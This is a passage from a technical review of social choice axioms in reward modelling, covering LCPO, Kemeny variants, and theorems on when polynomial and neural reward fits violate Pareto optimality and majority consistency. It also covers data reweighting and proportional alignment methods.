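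Reward modelling adds another source of ties. The linear model ranks all prompt-response pairs together, whereas annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt. In the Habermas Machine data, for instance, no statement can have more than three victories, so the 2,000 statements in a sample have only four possible scores. Tie-breaking would decide which questions the leximax Copeland rule dealt with first, and each placement restricts the weights available for later placements.

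### Estimating who agrees

LCPO needs only the majority and unanimous preferences rather than complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these preferences by sampling, or by fitting a vector to each voter's answers and predicting the rest. But Halpern and colleagues point out that real feedback covers a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of people.

A sample identifies the majority preference reasonably well unless the vote is close. Unanimity is much harder to estimate because a single dissenter breaks it. If 5% of a population disagrees with a preference, ten randomly chosen annotators will all support it about 60% of the time, and the rule will treat it as binding. The opposite error is also common. If 100 people agree but each has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong button, at least one wrong answer appears about 63% of the time and the constraint no longer applies.

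False constraints can also contradict one another. Nasipuri and colleagues note that if no linear function respects every pair on the unanimous list, LCPO can't fill even the first position and returns nothing. This can happen without any sampling error if voters' preferences aren't linear. For example, suppose everyone likes the middle alternative best in their case with one feature and values 0, 1 and 2. No linear function can rank it first, so every check fails.

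Their own method always returns an answer. It adds a separate correction to each alternative's linear score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies PO and PMC. It needs only one linear program, whereas LCPO could need about two million for the 2,000 statements in the Habermas Machine sample. In the one-feature case, a weight of 1 gives the scores 0, 1 and 2, and adding 1.001 to the middle alternative ranks it first. But a new response has no correction, so a reward model has to score it with the linear part alone, and the resulting ranking may violate either axiom.

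### A ranking without meaningful scores

Hollender and Kraiczy describe LCPO as a combinatorial approach, and look instead for guarantees compatible with loss-based training. Gradient descent improves a reward model through many small parameter changes that lower a loss, but LCPO has no loss. Developers also usually train the embedding together with the final weights, which makes the inequalities nonlinear in the unknowns, so a linear program can't check them.

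The rule also leaves the sizes of the rewards open. In the five-alternative example, the vectors (0.5, 3, 0.25) and (0.5, 10, 0.25) both satisfy the final program and produce the ranking B, z, A, C, D, but the first puts B 8.25 above z and the second puts it 29.25 above. In the usual training method, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly training favours high-reward responses. The size of a gap could therefore determine how often the model gives each answer, even though it reflects nothing about the voters. A developer could choose the smallest vector that satisfies the constraints, but the axioms give no reason to prefer it.

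If PO is the only requirement, a less drastic option is to keep the linear Bradley–Terry loss and minimise it over weight vectors that satisfy the unanimity inequalities, with a small margin in place of the 1. The loss is convex and the constraints are linear, so this remains a standard optimisation problem, and the gaps between scores again depend on the votes. This approach doesn't guarantee PMC, which Bradley–Terry violates even with free scores.

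### Kemeny's rule under the same restriction

Ge and colleagues define a linear version of the Kemeny rule that picks the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements with the ballots. This rule is loss-based, with ℓ equal to 1 when the scores contradict a voter and 0 otherwise. The loss isn't convex, so the theorem on convex losses doesn't apply. It is also flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it.

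Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC for the same reason as the unrestricted rule. It also satisfies separability. Disagreements add across groups, so a ranking with the fewest disagreements in each of two groups also has the fewest in the merged group.

It fails PO, although the unrestricted Kemeny rule satisfies PO. The counterexample has 20 alternatives, seven features and six voters. Ge and colleagues chose the features so that all voters agree on the order of seven small groups of alternatives. Within each group, the order depends on which of two weights is larger.

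| Condition on the weights | Pairs it decides | Voters who satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st above 2nd | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| 2nd above 3rd | 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 3rd above 4th | 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 4th above 5th | 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 5th above 6th | 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 6th above 7th | 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 7th above 1st | 3 | 5 of 6 |

The seven conditions form a cycle, so every weight vector breaks at least one of them. Breaking a condition that five voters satisfy raises the disagreements on each of its three pairs from one to five, which adds 12. Breaking the first condition contradicts all six voters, but only on one pair, so it adds 6. The rule therefore breaks the first condition, which gives 24 disagreements instead of 30. It ranks second the alternative that every voter ranks first, so majority consistency also fails.

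A convex loss can override a unanimous preference because the gap in scores is small. Linear Kemeny does not depend on the size of gaps, but it also fails unanimity because several partial disagreements can outweigh one preference that everybody shares.

With the unanimity constraint, the rule satisfies PO but no longer satisfies separability. The rule must now keep the first condition, and the six voters' rankings tie with 30 disagreements each. Suppose the tie-breaker picks the first voter's ranking. A second group consists of two people who share that ranking and one who satisfies every condition except the first. The rule returns the same ranking for this group because that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. In the merged group of nine, the preference that was unanimous among the six has one opponent, so the constraint no longer applies. Breaking the first condition gives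 32 disagreements in total, compared with 34 for the old ranking. The rule therefore reverses a preference that eight of the nine voters hold, although it upheld that preference for each group separately.

The Kemeny rule also takes a lot of computation. With d features, there can be on the order of m^d feasible rankings or more, and the only method Ge and colleagues offer is to try them all.

### Counting first places

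The same top-down procedure can convert other voting rules. Leximax plurality scores alternatives by how many voters rank them first, then fills each position with the highest-scoring alternative that can go there. Ge and colleagues prove that it satisfies majority consistency, winner monotonicity and separability. The alternative with the most first-place votes can always go on top because at least one voter ranks it first. First-place votes also add up when groups of voters merge.

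But it ignores the rest of each ballot. In the five-alternative example, it returns either B, C, D, z, A or C, B, D, z, A. D comes third although four of the five voters rank it last, and z comes fourth although all five rank it second. Alternatives that nobody ranks first all tie at zero, so a tie-breaker can reverse a unanimous preference between them.

| Rule restricted to feasible rankings | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Separability |
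|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax Copeland subject to PO | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny | no | yes | no | yes |
| Kemeny subject to PO | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leximax plurality | no | no | yes | yes |

### A simulation with noisy answers

Rawat also ran LCPO in the simulation of the six-alternative instance, where everyone prefers c′ to c and 60% of the voters belong to the majority group. The number of comparisons per pair ranged from 5 to 2,000, with thirty runs at each size. This version of LCPO broke ties by the size of the majorities.

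| | Linear Bradley–Terry | LCPO |
|---|---|---|
| PO violations at 2,000 comparisons per pair | 100% of runs | 0% |
| PMC violations at 2,000 comparisons per pair | 100% of runs | 0% |
| Effect of more data | violations rise to 100% | no PO violations at any size, no PMC violations by 100 comparisons |
| Minority's utility from the top-ranked alternative | −2 | −2 |

If the noise setting of 50 multiplies differences in utility, as is usual, each answer about c′ and c favours c′ with a probability of only about 62%. Five such answers would all agree on c′ about 9% of the time. LCPO's perfect PO record therefore suggests that the simulation gave it the unanimous preference as a known fact, so the simulation doesn't test whether the rule works when unanimity has to be estimated.

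The quick success on PMC is also largely due to the instance. Ranking a first requires a positive weight on the first feature, and ranking c′ above c then requires the second weight to be more than half the first. The majority's ranking is the only one that meets both conditions. Once LCPO is constrained to rank c′ above c, it only has to put a first to get everything else right. That is much easier than estimating each majority, since the votes between near-copies such as a and a′ are close to even.

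At 2,000 comparisons per pair, both methods most often ranked a first, although a is the minority's last choice, with a utility of −2. This was unavoidable for LCPO because 60% of the voters rank a first, so majority consistency requires a to win. Rawat therefore presents the result as a difference in axioms, not as a gain from the top-ranked alternative. LCPO corrected the order of c′ and c at the bottom of the ranking, but a language model trained to give the highest-scoring response would have given a under either method.

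## Polynomial and neural reward functions

Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (PO) keeps the reward function linear but does not minimise a loss. A developer who wants to keep the loss could use a more flexible reward function instead. Bradley–Terry satisfies PO when each candidate's score can be chosen freely, so a flexible enough reward function must restore PO on any given dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no level of flexibility fixed in advance is enough for every dataset, even if the voters' own reward functions are linear.

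Their Theorem 1 shows that, for every degree d, some set of voters and alternatives makes the best-fitting polynomial in the features of degree at most d violate both PO and pairwise majority consistency (PMC). Two features and three voters are enough. The loss must be strictly convex, differentiable and bounded below, with a positive slope at zero. These conditions hold for the Bradley–Terry loss, exp(x) and the squared loss (1 + x)², but not for the hinge loss, which Ge and colleagues' theorem for linear functions covers.

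### The construction for degree 1

The proof first finds the scores that the loss favours, then places the alternatives so that a function opposed to the voters' shared preferences produces those scores.

The degree-1 case needs four alternatives: a, a near-copy a′, and two others, b and c. Two voters have the vector (1, 0), so they care only about the first feature and rank the alternatives c, b, a′, a from best to worst. The third voter has the vector (0, 1) and ranks them a′, a, b, c. All three voters agree only that a′ is better than a.

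The first step is to find the best free scores while a and a′ are still the same point, with a shared score of 0. Predicted wins must equal actual wins for b and for c. Counting per voter, b wins two thirds of its comparisons with a, two thirds with a′ and one third with c, while c wins two thirds against each of the others:

2σ(r(b)) + σ(r(b) − r(c)) = 5/3

2σ(r(c)) + σ(r(c) − r(b)) = 2.

The solution is r(b) ≈ 0.521 and r(c) ≈ 0.876.

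The second step is to choose the features, x and y. We put a at the origin, and b and c at the points on the line y = 1 − 2x where −x − y equals their best scores. This gives b = (1.521, −2.041) and c = (1.876, −2.752). From a to b to c, x rises and y falls, as the voters' rankings require. Since b and c don't lie on one line through the origin, their scores determine both weights, so −x − y is the only best-fitting linear function.

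Finally, we move a′ to (δ, δ) for a small positive δ. Every voter now prefers a′ to a, but −x − y gives a′ a score of −2δ. For small enough δ, the best-fitting weights barely change and still rank a above a′. With δ = 0.01, the best-fitting weights are (−0.13, −0.39).

| Alternative | Features | Score for the two majority voters | Score for the third voter | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
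| a′ | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| b | (1.521, −2.041) | 1.521 | −2.041 | 0.595 |
| c | (1.876, −2.752) | 1.876 | −2.752 | 0.825 |

With these voters, the reversal occurs for δ up to about 0.013. PMC also fails. The majority's ranking is feasible, since the first feature alone produces it, but the fitted reward function orders a and a′ the opposite way.

The fitted weights are both negative, although no voter dislikes either feature. Among a, b and c, more of the first feature always comes with much less of the second, so the fit can match the majority's preferences by penalising the second feature. But a response with more of both features then always gets a lower score, which reverses every unanimous preference these voters could have. For example, the fit predicts that only 37% of voters would choose a response at (1, 1) over a.

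### Why curved functions don't help

A more flexible function might leave the rewards of b and c unchanged and bend upwards between a and a′. The proof prevents this by adding alternatives until no other polynomial of the same degree fits equally well.

For degree d, the proof draws d parallel lines, none of them through the origin, and puts d + 1 alternatives on each. Including a and a′, there are d(d + 1) + 2 alternatives, which is 4 for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. As before, the proof finds the best free scores while a and a′ coincide, then moves each alternative along its line to the point where −x − y equals its score.

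Suppose another polynomial of degree at most d gave the same scores as −x − y. The difference between the two would be zero at d + 1 points on each of the d lines. Along a line, the difference is a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, so with d + 1 zeros it must be zero on the whole line. It would therefore be a constant times d linear factors, one for each line. It must also be zero at the origin, where none of those factors is zero, so the constant is zero. This makes −x − y the only best fit, whatever degree the developer allows. Moving a′ to (δ, δ) then has the same effect as for degree 1.

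### Networks with one hidden layer

In their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, Hollender and Kraiczy claim the failure only for polynomials. A later revision of the paper adds Theorem 3, on small neural networks. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The reward is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus another constant. The width is the number of neurons, and "one hidden layer" means that no neuron takes input from another.

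Theorem 3 fixes a width d of at least 2 and the same kind of loss as before. It states that, for some finite bound W, the rule can fail PO when every network parameter must lie between −W and W. The proof also works for any larger finite bound if the near-copy is made closer. The theorem mentions only PO, but its example also violates PMC, because the majority again ranks by the first feature and a single neuron can reproduce that ranking.

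Networks need a longer argument because quite different parameters can give the same scores. Since the proof can't show that only one network fits best, it shows that all the best-fitting networks agree near the pair it will later separate.

Each neuron bends the reward function along a line. The proof constructs a function of x + y that uses all d bends, with slopes −1, −M, −M² and so on for some number M above 1. It places many alternatives on each straight piece so that this function reproduces the best free scores. The rest of the argument concerns any other network that fits equally well:

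1. Its d bend lines divide the plane into at most q = 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 regions. Each straight piece holds 3q alternatives, so at least three of them share a region. No three lie on one line, so their scores fix the slope there, and the network must have each of the required slopes somewhere.
2. Every slope of the network is a sum of contributions from some of its neurons. Except for finitely many values of M, which the proof avoids, the d required slopes can arise only if all the bend lines are parallel to those of the constructed function.
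3. Moving between d different slopes takes at least d − 1 bends, so at most one neuron could still bend the function near the pair. The scores on either side of that stretch lie on a straight line, which rules out a single bend.

Near the pair, the scores from every best-fitting network therefore fall as x + y increases. Moving one of the two alternatives by δ in the first feature and 2δ in the second makes every voter prefer it, but if δ is small, every best-fitting network scores it lower.

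The continuity step requires the bound on the network's parameters. The polynomial proof also starts with bounded coefficients, but the bound can then be removed because the loss is convex in the coefficients, so a best fit inside the bounds is also the best fit overall. A network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so its bound can't be removed in the same way. The restriction seems mild, since any trained network has finite parameters.

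The restriction to one hidden layer is more serious. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width that take a frozen embedding as input, and to transformers (the architecture of current language models) of any fixed size, again with suitable parameter bounds. They don't prove this, and the proof for one layer counts straight bend lines, an argument that doesn't carry over directly to deeper networks.

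### The dataset comes after the model

Both theorems fix the size of the reward function first and then construct a dataset on which it fails. No single dataset makes reward functions of every size fail. In the four-alternative example, degree 2 is enough to avoid the violation. The four points don't lie on one line, so a quadratic can give them any four scores. The best scores are about 1.51 for c, 1.14 for both b and a′, and 0 for a. These respect the unanimous preference for a′ over a, but they still violate PMC because they tie b with a′, while two of the three voters prefer b.

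A polynomial of degree N − 1 can give any scores to N alternatives with different features. A neural network with one hidden neuron per alternative can do the same if its weights are allowed to be large enough. The exchange argument for free scores then applies, so any finite best fit to complete comparisons satisfies PO on the alternatives in the data.

The constructions for networks also need far more alternatives than the network has parameters. A network with two input features and width 10 has 41 parameters, and the proof uses 1,683 alternatives. Fewer may be enough, but the constructions give no reason to expect problems when a reward model has many more parameters than training responses, as may well be the case for large reward models.

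Avoiding the theorem in this way protects unanimous preferences only between responses in the data. The quadratic that gives the four alternatives their best scores would respect every unanimous preference across the plane only if its slope in each feature were never negative. But the slopes of a quadratic change at a constant rate, so a slope that isn't constant becomes negative somewhere. If both slopes were constant, the function would be linear, and no linear function gives those four scores. Every quadratic that corrects the order of a and a′ therefore reverses some other unanimous preference, possibly between responses that nobody has compared. The quadratic with the best scores must also be very steep near a, because its value rises by 1.14 from a to a′, a distance of about 0.014.

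The total correction that Nasipuri and colleagues' method adds to linear scores gives one estimate of how much flexibility a real dataset requires. On 500 questions from the Habermas Machine data, with a required gap of 0.00001 between scores, the total was about 0.0021. Without any features, separating four statements by that gap takes a total correction of 0.00004 per question, or 0.02 for all 500. The linear part thus reduced the required correction by roughly nine tenths, so these preferences were close to linear. But the method fitted its 768 weights to the same questions, and new ones might need larger corrections.

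### Richer features and the two parts of the loss

A developer can also make a reward model more flexible by giving it more detailed features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, from June 2026, argues that this has a cost. It compares the Bradley–Terry loss with that of an ideal predictor, which knows the exact share of voters who prefer one response to another for every pair. The excess over the ideal loss splits exactly into two terms:

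excess loss = E[D(p, p̃)] + E[D(p̃, q)].

Here E is an average over pairs of responses, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p is the actual share of voters who prefer the first response, and q is the share that the fitted scores predict. The reward model can't distinguish responses with identical features, so p̃ averages p over all pairs with the same features. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the differences in votes that the features don't capture. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far q is from p̃.

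The paper illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle of three responses, in which each majority is two thirds. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the averaged shares are all one half. Equal scores match these shares exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and the excess is all embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the cycle produces a positive agreement cost.

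The paper concludes from this and a lower bound on the excess loss that both the coarsest and the richest features can be worse than intermediate ones. But in the cycle, equal scores are the best choice with either set of features, so the excess is about 0.057 per comparison for both, and the finer features only move the loss from one term to the other.

The same reasoning applies whenever each richer set of features preserves every distinction made by the previous one, as the paper assumes, and the score can be any function of the features. Any scores that were possible before are still possible, and the ideal loss hasn't changed, so the lowest attainable excess loss can't rise. Agreement cost may rise, but at the best fit it can't rise by more than embedding loss falls.

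The paper's lower bound applies to a narrower set of reward functions. For each pair, the predicted share may not be more lopsided than the averaged share p̃. The paper calls this a mild condition, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the five-person example at the start violates it, because it predicts that 78% prefer a to c when only 60% do. The condition can even create the cost that the paper describes:

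| Features in the five-person example | Lowest total loss | Lowest total loss under the paper's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Don't distinguish a from b | 8.47 | 8.47 |
| Distinguish all three | 8.39 | 8.97 |

The richer features reduce the loss when scores are unrestricted. Under the condition, they increase the loss because the close votes between a and b and between a and c now limit the gaps between scores.

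The paper also reports experiments on synthetic votes and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In the synthetic experiments, each added feature preserved the earlier distinctions and each distinguishable group of responses had its own score, so adding features could not have raised the total if the scores had been exact best fits. The increase must come from how the researchers fitted or estimated the scores, for example from sampling error. Richer features can lead to overfitting, but that is a different problem from the conflict between voters that the decomposition describes.

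These results are consistent with Hollender and Kraiczy's theorems, which restrict a different part of the model. The theorems keep the features fixed and limit the function that turns features into scores, whereas the June paper varies the features and allows any function. In the four-alternative example, all the alternatives have different features, so the embedding loss is zero. The linear fit still has an excess loss of about 0.73 per voter, summed over the six pairs, and choosing the scores freely would reduce it to 0.45. The difference comes from requiring the function to be linear, and the decomposition counts it as agreement cost even though the majorities form no cycle.

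Coarse features can cause PO violations even when the score can be any function of them. Suppose that everyone ranks four responses a > b > c > d, but the features can't distinguish a from c or b from d. The responses a and c together win three of their four comparisons with b and d, so the fit scores them ln 3 higher than b and d. It therefore ranks c above b, although everyone prefers b. Features that distinguish all four responses remove this violation if the score function is flexible enough.

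## Choosing the comparison data to protect unanimity

A flexible reward function can match every unanimous preference in the data and still reverse unanimous preferences between responses that nobody compared. Hollender and Kraiczy also study an approach that keeps the linear reward function and the loss but changes which comparisons the loss adds up. Developers of reward models already choose which pairs of responses to compare. If the voters are written principles and a language model judges the pairs, extra comparisons are also easy to collect.

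### Comparisons as directions

A voter with the vector v prefers b to a exactly when v·(b − a) > 0. The preference depends only on the difference vector b − a, so a linear voter judges any two pairs with the same difference vector the same way. The direction of the difference vector determines which voters prefer b. Its length doesn't change any voter's preference, but it scales the gap between the fitted scores, θ·(b − a), and so affects how strongly the comparison influences the fit. This is how the long, disputed comparisons in the six-alternative example outweighed the short unanimous one.

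This view allows a definition of Pareto optimality (PO) that doesn't refer to a list of alternatives. A fitted vector θ satisfies PO over all directions if, for every direction x,

vᵢ·x > 0 for every voter i implies θ·x > 0.

The condition covers responses that don't exist yet. If all voters favour some direction, the condition requires θ to lie in the cone of the voters' vectors, as the average in the Moral Machine does.

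### Evenly spread directions and equal lengths

Hollender and Kraiczy's Theorem 4 concerns an idealised dataset in which comparisons cover all directions evenly, every difference vector has length 1, and every voter answers every comparison. The loss must be convex, differentiable, nondecreasing and bounded below, with a positive slope at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss and exp(x) qualify, but the squared loss (1 + x)² doesn't. If at least two voters have vectors in different directions, a best-fitting linear reward function exists, and every best fit satisfies PO over all directions.

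The proof relies on the directions being evenly spread. Because of this symmetry, each voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's vector. Turning θ without changing its length also leaves the sizes of the score gaps the same overall. If θ turns towards a voter's vector, more of those gaps agree with that voter's preferences, so the voter's loss falls.

Now suppose that every voter favours a direction x of length 1 but θ·x is negative. Reflecting θ across the plane perpendicular to x, as in the argument for the angular mean, gives

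θ′ = θ − 2(θ·x)x,

which has the same length as θ. For each voter, vᵢ·θ′ exceeds vᵢ·θ by −2(θ·x)(vᵢ·x), which is positive. The new vector is closer to every voter at once, so every voter's loss falls and θ was not the best fit. (Hollender and Kraiczy use a slightly different vector, also made by adding some of x to θ.) If θ·x is exactly zero, some direction very close to x also has everyone's support and gives a negative value. The zero vector can't be the best fit either, because moving it slightly towards x lowers the loss.

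For Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting direction has a simple formula. The loss on a score gap s in the voter's favour is

ln(1 + exp(−s)) = ln(2 cosh(s/2)) − s/2.

The first term is the same for s and −s, so its total over all directions depends only on the length of θ. If each vᵢ has length 1, the second term adds up to a negative multiple of θ·vᵢ. The total loss is therefore smallest when θ points in the direction of the average of the voters' unit vectors. On this ideal dataset, pooling everyone's comparisons gives the same ranking as fitting each voter separately, scaling the vectors to length 1 and averaging them.

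In the six-alternative example, the average unit vector is about (0.14, 0.47), which puts c′ above c, unlike the fit to the original comparisons.

### Why equal lengths matter

In their ICLR abstract, Hollender and Kraiczy claimed that when data uniformly cover the embedding space, broad classes of loss-based rules "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees". The later version is more cautious, and its Proposition 1 shows that Bradley–Terry can violate Pareto optimality even when the directions are evenly spread, if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others.

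The proof uses two features and two groups with nearly opposite vectors. Suppose that 55% of the voters have a vector at 45° from the first feature's axis, and the other 45% have one at 224°. The two groups agree only on directions between 134° and 135°, and θ respects all of those only if its angle is between 45° and 224°. When all comparisons have the same length, the Bradley–Terry fit is at about 49.5°. If the lengths instead follow an ellipse, with comparisons along the second feature twice as long as those along the first, the fit moves to about 42° and reverses everything the two groups agree on. This happens because a smaller weight on the second feature now produces the same score gaps, so the fit lowers that weight.

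Hollender and Kraiczy's version needs only a slight stretch if the groups are close enough to equal in size and opposite in views. Theorem 4 still holds when comparisons vary in length, as long as each length is drawn from the same bounded distribution regardless of the comparison's direction or who answers it.

### Normalising and reweighting real comparisons

A developer can equalise the lengths without collecting new data by dividing each score gap by the distance between the two responses' embeddings before computing the loss. Linear voters' answers stay the same. In the six-alternative example with ε = 0.01, this step alone changes the Bradley–Terry fit from (0.456, 0.024) to about (0.37, 1.14), which ranks c′ above c and matches the majority's whole ranking.

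The directions in that example are still very uneven, and the repair depends on how often voters compare c′ and c, the pair they agree on. If they compared each of the other fourteen pairs 30 times as often, the normalised fit would reverse the unanimous preference again. Reweighting addresses this by giving comparisons in rare directions more weight. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. If a direction never occurs, reweighting can't help, and the developer has to collect new comparisons. Correcting for how often each pair was compared, as one can with free scores, doesn't balance the directions, because different pairs may point the same way.

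A drawback of normalising is that it gives a comparison between two near-identical responses as much influence as one between very different responses. Real judges are probably less reliable when comparing near-identical responses, and the tiny difference between the embeddings may reflect wording irrelevant to every principle.

Normalising without reweighting can create a violation of PO that the plain Bradley–Terry fit avoids. Suppose difference vectors follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with twice the spread along the second feature. The plain fit satisfies PO over all directions, because rescaling the second feature spreads the directions evenly and makes the lengths independent of direction, and rescaling a feature doesn't change which linear reward function fits best. But setting all lengths to 1 in the original features leaves the directions crowded around the second axis.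 For groups of 55% and 45% with vectors at 45° and 226°, the normalised fit is at about 47°, just outside the cone spanned by the two vectors.

"Evenly spread" has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of each feature, and that choice affects how the rule settles disagreements. Suppose that half the voters care only about the first feature and half only about the second. On evenly spread data, Bradley–Terry gives the features equal weight. If the developer doubles the second feature's values and spreads the comparisons evenly on the new scale, then, measured on the old scale, the second feature gets twice the weight of the first. Both fits satisfy PO, which doesn't determine how much influence each group should have. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding space has a natural standard of evenness.

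They also prove no bound on how many comparisons a finite dataset would need, and they name this as a natural next step. In the case they care about most, such a bound could not guarantee PO over all directions. Three principles span at most three dimensions of an embedding that may have hundreds, so their cone has no thickness in the remaining dimensions. With a random finite sample, the fit will almost certainly fall slightly outside the cone and reverse the preference along some direction that all three principles favour by a tiny margin. A useful bound would have to cover only directions that every principle favours by more than some minimum margin.

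Hollender and Kraiczy report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show whether normalising or reweighting reduces violations in a trained reward model. The theory also assumes a fixed embedding. Training the embedding along with the weights changes the difference vectors, so data that start balanced may not stay balanced.

### Why PMC still fails

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) extends to all directions in a similar way. If some vector agrees with every direction that a strict majority favours, the rule must return such a vector. Theorem 5 states that any strictly convex loss that meets the conditions of Theorem 4 violates this requirement on the ideal dataset.

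The proof uses two groups, one with the vector (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). The larger group is a majority in every direction, so PMC requires the rule to adopt its vector, up to length. When the groups are equal in size, the best fit must treat the two features alike. The best fit also changes continuously with the group sizes, so it can't jump to the larger group's vector as soon as that group passes 50%.

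With Bradley–Terry, the fitted weights are proportional to the two groups' sizes. The groups disagree in half of all directions, and the table gives the share of those directions in which the second group wins.

| Size of second group | Bradley–Terry fit | Disputes won under Bradley–Terry | Disputes won under PMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.90, 0.10) | 7% | 0% |
| 30% | (0.70, 0.30) | 26% | 0% |
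| 49% | (0.51, 0.49) | 49% | 0% |
| 51% | (0.49, 0.51) | 51% | 100% |

If 2% of the voters change groups in the middle of this range, PMC's reward function turns by 90°, whereas Bradley–Terry's turns by about 2°. Hollender and Kraiczy have doubts about PMC because of this jump, and they say that many applications may call for a compromise between the groups.

### Majority rule or proportional influence

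The same dispute arises for ordinary rankings. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, consider a website that lets a user sort hotels with 60% weight on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location. The Kemeny rule, which minimises the total number of disagreements, returns the price ranking regardless of the other two. Lederer and colleagues prefer another rule that Kemeny proposed in 1959, which squares each ranking's number of disagreements before adding them up. Squaring heavily penalises disagreeing with any one ranking on many pairs.

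When there are only two input rankings, the Squared Kemeny rule divides the pairs they order differently between them in proportion to their weights, as closely as whole numbers allow. In a real list of six hotels, the price and review rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the rule's output matched the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the review ranking on three.

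In the five-person example, the groups of three and two disagree on how to rank a against b and a against c. The Kemeny rule ranks both pairs as the larger group does. Squared Kemeny follows each group on one pair and returns b, a, c, which is the Bradley–Terry ranking that PMC rules out.

The Kemeny and Squared Kemeny rules differ mainly in one axiom. Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that the Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality (equal treatment of alternatives), reinforcement (a form of separability) and a majority axiom. Lederer and colleagues replace the majority axiom with proportional division between two rankings, add a mild continuity condition, and prove that only Squared Kemeny satisfies the resulting set of axioms. Squared Kemeny also satisfies PO, so proportional influence is compatible with unanimity.

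With more than two rankings, the guarantee is weaker. The general bound allows a ranking with 80% of the weight to lose up to half of all pairs, and it gives no guarantee to a ranking with 50% or less. Lederer and colleagues calculated that, with six alternatives, the rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking with about 17% of the weight.

There are good reasons to want PMC in other settings. Lederer and colleagues accept that majority rule is desirable in elections, and also when votes are noisy readings of a true ranking. In the second case, compromising with the minority partly means accommodating errors. PMC also makes the result independent of how the developer scaled the features or sampled the comparisons, as long as some ranking or vector agrees with every majority. A proportional rule doesn't guarantee this independence. Squared Kemeny is also easier to manipulate, since it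 violates a weak form of strategyproofness that the Kemeny rule satisfies.

PMC therefore suits annotators who are judging which answer is factually correct. It suits written principles less well, because a developer who weights helpfulness at 51% and harmlessness at 49% presumably doesn't want the model to ignore harmlessness whenever the two conflict.

### Proportional probabilities

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim and colleagues apply proportionality to the probabilities of a model's responses. They group people by their favourite response and propose two axioms.

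Population-proportional alignment requires a rule to give each group's favourite a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population. The positive fraction α may depend on the profile, and α = 1 means exact proportionality.

Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the group makes up a share w of the population, the probability of its favourite can be at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it contains everyone.

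The first axiom is incompatible with giving probability 1 to every Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the majority requirement gives probability 0 to the response the other 49% prefer. Kim and colleagues conclude that a developer has to choose between the axiom and the majority requirement or settle for a mixture.

Choosing a random person and giving that person's favourite response would satisfy both axioms perfectly, but pairwise vote shares don't reveal people's favourites. For example, an electorate split equally between the rankings a > b > c, b > a > c and c > a > b produces the same vote shares as one in which two thirds hold a > b > c and one third hold c > b > a. Yet b is the favourite of a third of the voters in the first electorate and of none in the second.

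Everyone whose favourite is b votes for b in every comparison, so the share of people who rank b first can't exceed b's worst vote share, u(b). Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the five-person example, the worst shares are 60% for a, 40% for b and 0% for c. These add up to 100%, so each response's probability equals its share of first places.

The method is less accurate when the limits add up to much more than 100%. If the population splits evenly on every pair of M responses, the method gives each response a probability of 1/M, even if half the population has the same favourite. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that no method based on vote shares can guarantee α above 2/M for every profile. Their guarantee against manipulation is also loose, since it allows a group of 40% to raise its favourite's probability to as much as 70%.

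To let developers move towards majority rule, Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to u·exp(βu), where u is the response's limit and a larger β favours responses with higher limits. As β grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner, if there is one, approaches 1. They say that the method satisfies PMC as β tends to infinity, but this holds only because their definition lets all the losing responses tie at zero. The method fails PMC for any finite β.

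A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is the average share of people who prefer the recommended film to one picked at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Bradley–Terry, then the top-scoring film | 78% | 0 |

The lower win rate is expected, because the method sometimes recommends a film that most people like less. Fine-tuning a language model with 3 billion parameters gave less clear results. The evaluators were simulated, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other. When the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, α was 0.14 with the proportional method and 0.13 with DPO, a common method that trains directly on comparisons. When they differed over whether the style should be friendly or unfriendly, α was 0.50 with the proportional method and 0.38 with DPO. Kim and colleagues call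 these results initial evidence and note that measuring proportionality in language models remains difficult.

Proportional probabilities also divide influence differently from a compromise vector. If harmlessness has 20% of the weight, a lottery over the top-ranked response under each principle gives the most harmless response about one time in five. With a linear reward function, the same weight makes harmlessness count towards the score of every response, which is probably closer to what a developer who writes such a list of principles wants.

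## Near-duplicate alternatives and reweighted likelihood

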